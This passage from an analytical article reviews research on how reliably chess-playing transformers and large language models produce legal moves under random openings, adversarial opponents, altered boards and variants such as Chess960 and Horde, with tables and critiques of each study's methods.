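| 500,000 random | 96.3% | 95.4% | 100% |
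| 2 million random | 99.1% | 85.4% | 99.9% |
| 10 million random | 99.9% | 67.3% | 99.4% |
| 500,000 high-quality | 96.4% | 82.3% | 100% |
| 8 million Stockfish | 99.8% | 14.9% | 64.4% |
| 16 million Lichess | 99.9% | 10.7% | 48.1% |

None of the 24 models was sound. The last three rows show that a high legal-move rate guarantees little. The Lichess model is nearly perfect on unseen games but fails almost half the time against the attacker.

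More training games helped consistently. The effect of the even-spreading target is harder to judge. The target makes sense in principle because a network trained on good games gets no signal that separates illegal moves from legal ones that players avoid. But the Lichess model trained with it failed in 91.4% of games against a random opponent, compared with 10.7% for ordinary training.

The likely reason is the length of the games. Balogh and Jelasity removed all training games longer than 150 half-moves, and many of their models broke down abruptly beyond that length. The even-spreading model has no preference for good moves, so it rarely finishes off an opponent. Its games against the random opponent lasted 132 moves on average after the opening ten, compared with 50 for the ordinary model. A model that wins quickly doesn't reach the lengths at which it would fail. The failure rates therefore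 partly measure how well each model plays, not just how well it knows the rules.

Some failures also came from patterns in the training data. About 70% of the Lichess games end early, mostly because a player resigns. When the ordinary Lichess model had to respond to White moves it had chosen itself, most of its failures were predictions that the game had ended when it hadn't.

### Random openings make the rules less reliable

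The Lichess models looked fairly robust when play began with openings from their training data. Balogh and Jelasity then replaced those openings with random legal moves, much as Karvonen had done.

| Opening | Random opponent | Random opponent, board probe in training | Attacker | Attacker, board probe in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the training games | 10.7% | 7.5% | about 38% | about 35% |
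| 20 random moves | 24.4% | 22.1% | 66.7% | 65.9% |
| 40 random moves | 36.0% | 27.2% | 78.5% | 73.5% |
| 60 random moves | 49.5% | 34.3% | 86.4% | 79.7% |

The percentages are shares of games with a failure, and the attacker here is the original version that looks for a single illegal reply.

These results suggest that imitating weak players doesn't explain all of Karvonen's drop. Weak players still make legal moves, yet the model's failures against a random opponent more than doubled after 20 random moves. A similar rise in Karvonen's games could account for up to about half of the 26 points his edit didn't restore. The comparison is rough because his networks read characters instead of squares and played against Stockfish.

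Balogh and Jelasity conclude that adding the board probe to training hardly helps. Most of their results fit that conclusion, but after 60 random moves, adding the probe reduced failures against the random opponent from 49.5% to 34.3%. Each figure comes from 1,000 games, so chance in the games can't easily explain the gap, though each also comes from a single trained model. Learning to output the board may matter most when the game is so strange that familiar continuations no longer help.

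### A board-reading network on altered boards

In October 2025, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár published the closest equivalent for a network that reads the board, *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*. They trained a 270-million-parameter transformer on ChessBench to predict the best move from a FEN string. The labels come from Stockfish 16, and they used the newer Stockfish 17 only to evaluate the network's moves in testing.

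Before training, the researchers removed about 2.5 million positions that can arise only through pawn promotion, such as those with three white queens or two bishops on squares of the same colour, leaving 525 million. They then tested the network on the kinds of position they had removed and on others that never occur in ordinary chess. The network could choose any of the 1,968 moves, legal or not.

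| Test positions | Legal moves | Matches Stockfish's top move | Among Stockfish's top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% | 96.9% |
| Ordinary game positions | 100% | 56.3% | 94.2% |
| Puzzles with promoted pieces | 99.6% | 67.7% | 92.9% |
| Games with extra pieces of one type | 97.2% | 30.5% | 43.1% |
| Games with two same-coloured bishops | 97.6% | 30.6% | 50.5% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% | 88.8% |
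| Other shuffled starting positions | 97.0% | 22.8% | 84.6% |
| White rooks and up to 15 knights against a lone king | 90.2% | 2.0% | 13.8% |

Most chosen moves are still legal, including nine out of ten on boards with up to 15 knights. Mészáros and colleagues take this as evidence of *compositional generalisation*, the ability to apply learned rules to new combinations. A network that had only memorised typical positions would have no basis for moving a third queen correctly.

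They also followed one example through training. The network first learned to move only its own pieces and later settled on a particular piece. It learned to choose legal moves in ordinary positions before it did in the unusual ones.

The evidence for understanding the simple rules is good. A queen moves the same way whether or not there are two others, so a network that computes each piece's moves separately would pass most of these tests. The evidence for understanding strategy is weaker, but the third column probably exaggerates the decline. A side with three queens can often win with almost any move, so Stockfish's preference among winning moves is close to arbitrary. Even on ordinary positions, Stockfish 17 agreed with the original ChessBench label in only 63 of 100 cases. Measuring how much each move reduces the chance of winning would be fairer than counting exact matches.

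The top-ten column makes the Chess960 results look too good. A shuffled starting position has at most 20 legal moves, so a random legal move would be among the top ten about half the time. The network's choices also look habitual. It opened with d4 or c4 in 72% of the 959 Chess960 starts, compared with 28% for Stockfish, which varied its first move much more. The cause is the training positions, nearly all of which descend from one arrangement of the back rank, and not the labels, which came from the same engine family as Stockfish.

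### Whole games in Chess960 and Horde

Mészáros and colleagues also entered the network in tournaments against five weak settings of Stockfish, playing 100 games against each. One tournament used Chess960, and another used Horde, a variant in which White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all of them. For Horde, they used Fairy-Stockfish, a version of the engine that supports variants.

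| Variant | Legal moves | Score against the engines | Place out of six | Lichess rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard chess | 99.92% | 61% | 3rd | 1550 (±45) |
| Chess960 | 99.36% | 36% | 5th | 1571 (±51) |
| Horde | 95.96% | 15% | 6th | 1178 (±68) |

Relative to the average of the five engine settings, the network was about 240 Elo points weaker in Chess960 than in standard chess. It was weaker even though the strong version of Stockfish played the first ten moves for each side in these games, so the network didn't have to handle the shuffled opening itself.

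On Lichess, by contrast, its ratings in the two variants were almost equal. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that people also rely on familiar patterns and lose strength in Chess960, whereas an engine searches the same way from any start. That is plausible, but the ratings don't show it reliably because they come from separate pools, and 57% of the Chess960 games were against humans, compared with 14% of the games in standard bullet (a very fast time control).

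The network won 31 Horde games as White, and the paper's table of wins, with no draws, implies that it won 45 as Black. The paper's text gives 76 wins as Black, which is the total for both colours, and treats the difference between the colours as a sign that the network adapted to Black's new goal. Black won 61% of the games between the engines. The network may therefore have done better as Black because that side is easier to play, though the network's habit of capturing pieces would also suit Black's goal.

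The tested model's strength in standard chess also shows that its results may not carry over to the original ChessBench model, which learned action-values and reached a rating of 2299 against Lichess bots. Action-value networks pick illegal moves even in ordinary positions, so the good legality scores in altered positions depend on the cloning target as well as the input.

### Legal moves also depend on the training positions

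In *Generalization or Memorization?* (2026), Ethan Tang trained three copies of a 25-million-parameter network that reads a position as text and outputs the best move. He tested them on 300 puzzles with a forced checkmate in one, two or three moves.

| Training positions | Legal moves | Best move found |
|---|---|---|
| 54,681 from Stockfish games | 28.3% | 2.2% |
| 13.3 million from Lichess puzzles | 98.5% | 81.7% |
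| Both sets | 99.5% | 84.6% |

The input and target were the same in all three rows, so the failure in the first row comes from the training data. Tang concludes that the distribution of positions is a dominant factor in whether a network makes legal moves. The experiment can't show this, because the puzzle set was also 244 times larger. The network trained on 25 billion characters from the small set, so it must have seen each position thousands of times. Ruoss and colleagues found that board-reading networks of a similar size overfit when trained on only 10,000 games. Training on 54,681 puzzle positions would show how much of the failure comes from the type of position and how much from the shortage of data.

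### Rules that depend on the king

In puzzles with promoted pieces, the network of Mészáros and colleagues made illegal moves only by moving pinned pieces. This happened in 4 of the 342 puzzles that contained a pin. A piece's own movement depends mostly on nearby squares or open lines, but a pin also involves the king and an enemy piece that may be far away.

General-purpose language models have similar trouble on a larger scale. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) tested models up to GPT-5 on positions with randomly placed pieces. These positions did not come from games, so the models must have received some description of the board rather than a list of moves. The side to move was in check in 54% of the random positions, compared with 0.4% of the positions closest to ordinary games.

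When in check, the models made illegal moves at rates ranging from 21.9% for GPT-5 with moderate reasoning to 99.3% for GPT-3.5. When not in check, the rates ranged from 0.9% to 87.8%. Positions in check produced 57–97% of all illegal moves. Random placement therefore raised the error rate partly by creating checks, and the same models would have had lower error rates on a test with fewer checks.

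Both board-reading and move-reading models make these errors. In the games against attackers, Balogh and Jelasity's move-reading models often tried to move a piece that had no legal move, for example because it was blocked or the king was in check.

### What each input rules out

A move list starts from the standard position, so a move-reading model can't receive a Chess960 start or a Horde position. Legal moves from the standard position can't produce most of the shuffled back ranks, because the bishops, queen and king can't leave their starting squares without a pawn move or a capture. A PGN header can give a different starting position in FEN, but a model that used it would be reading a board.

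The tests with promoted pieces would work for both kinds of network, because their positions come from real games with known moves. Comparing the networks on the same positions would show whether the extra work of tracking a promoted piece makes a move-reading model less reliable.

A move list also grows as the game goes on, which creates the length problem. The FEN string in ChessBench has a fixed length, but it omits the earlier positions. Mészáros and colleagues report that their network drew 41% of its standard bullet games on Lichess, compared with 5% of its tournament games. They attribute the difference to threefold repetition, which Stockfish can avoid.

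A network will imitate weak players after random moves only if it was trained to predict players' moves and its input contains evidence of their skill. Maia-3 reads earlier boards, which could provide some of that evidence, but it also receives both players' ratings, so a researcher can ask for strong moves directly. A move-reading model could instead be trained on Stockfish's action-values, which don't reward modelling the player. If it still lost as much strength after a random opening as Karvonen's networks did, the likely cause would be difficulty following an unfamiliar game.
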